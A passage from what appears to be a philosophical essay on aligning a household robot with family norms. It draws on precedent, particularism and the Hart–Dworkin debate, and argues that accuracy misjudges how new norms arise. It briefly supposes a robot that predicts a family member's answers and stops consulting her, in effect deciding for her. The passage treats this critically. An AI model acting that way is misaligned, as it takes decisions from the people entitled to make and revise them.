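A generalist might also argue that the priority order is itself a set of principles. "A waiting friend outweighs rain" is general, it guides later decisions, and the robot can cite it to explain them. Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions philosophers who think that contributory principles can be ranked by importance, and others who leave the balance to unaided judgement. The priority order falls between the two. It ranks sets of factors as well as single ones, leaves most pairs unranked, and grows only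 when somebody judges a case. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* contrasts building such an order with making rules, but it also proves that the two descriptions are equivalent, so it is hard to deny that the entries work as principles once they exist. The generalist is right about how the robot decides forced cases, though the particularist can still say that no entry in the order guided the person who first decided an open one.

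### When a decision makes the norm

An open case may have no right answer for that person to find. Theories of learning usually assume that there is one. For example, two advertisements either describe the same product or they do not, whether or not anyone has checked. Similarly, when Hartline and colleagues show that inaccuracy disappears, they measure it against a correct outcome that exists before the court rules.

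A household may have no existing norm for the robot to find. If the mother already has a firm view about promises and rain, the robot discovers it by asking her. But if she has never thought about it, her answer creates the norm. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that courts are often in this position. In a passage that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes, he argued that courts have to balance competing interests where existing rules and precedents do not settle a case. His critic Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which follows from the principles that best justify the past decisions as a whole. On Dworkin's view, the reason model leaves a situation open only because the a fortiori constraint is a weak tool for interpreting precedents.

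The childminder example gives some support to Hart. The norm for dry, late evenings with a friend waiting depended on whether the father or the grandmother had decided first, although each person's opinions were the same in both orders and the case base was consistent in both. A test that accepted only one of these norms would count the other as an error. Dworkin could insist that one of them is mistaken, but he would need something beyond the family's decisions to say which.

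Accuracy is therefore a good measure of success in forced situations, where a robot can clearly get the outcome wrong. In open situations it measures at most how well the robot predicts what somebody would say. A robot that predicted the grandmother's answers perfectly and stopped asking her would score 100%. But the father could reasonably refuse to treat its predictions as precedents, because nobody with authority in the family had made those decisions. The grandmother would also lose the chance to change her mind when she heard what her reason implied for other evenings.

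An evaluation of such a robot would therefore have to examine how each new norm came about as well as the outcomes, because the robot can predict every answer correctly and still acquire its norms in the wrong way. The evaluation could record whether someone entitled to decide did so, whether they understood how widely their reason would apply, and whether the people affected by the norm could challenge it.
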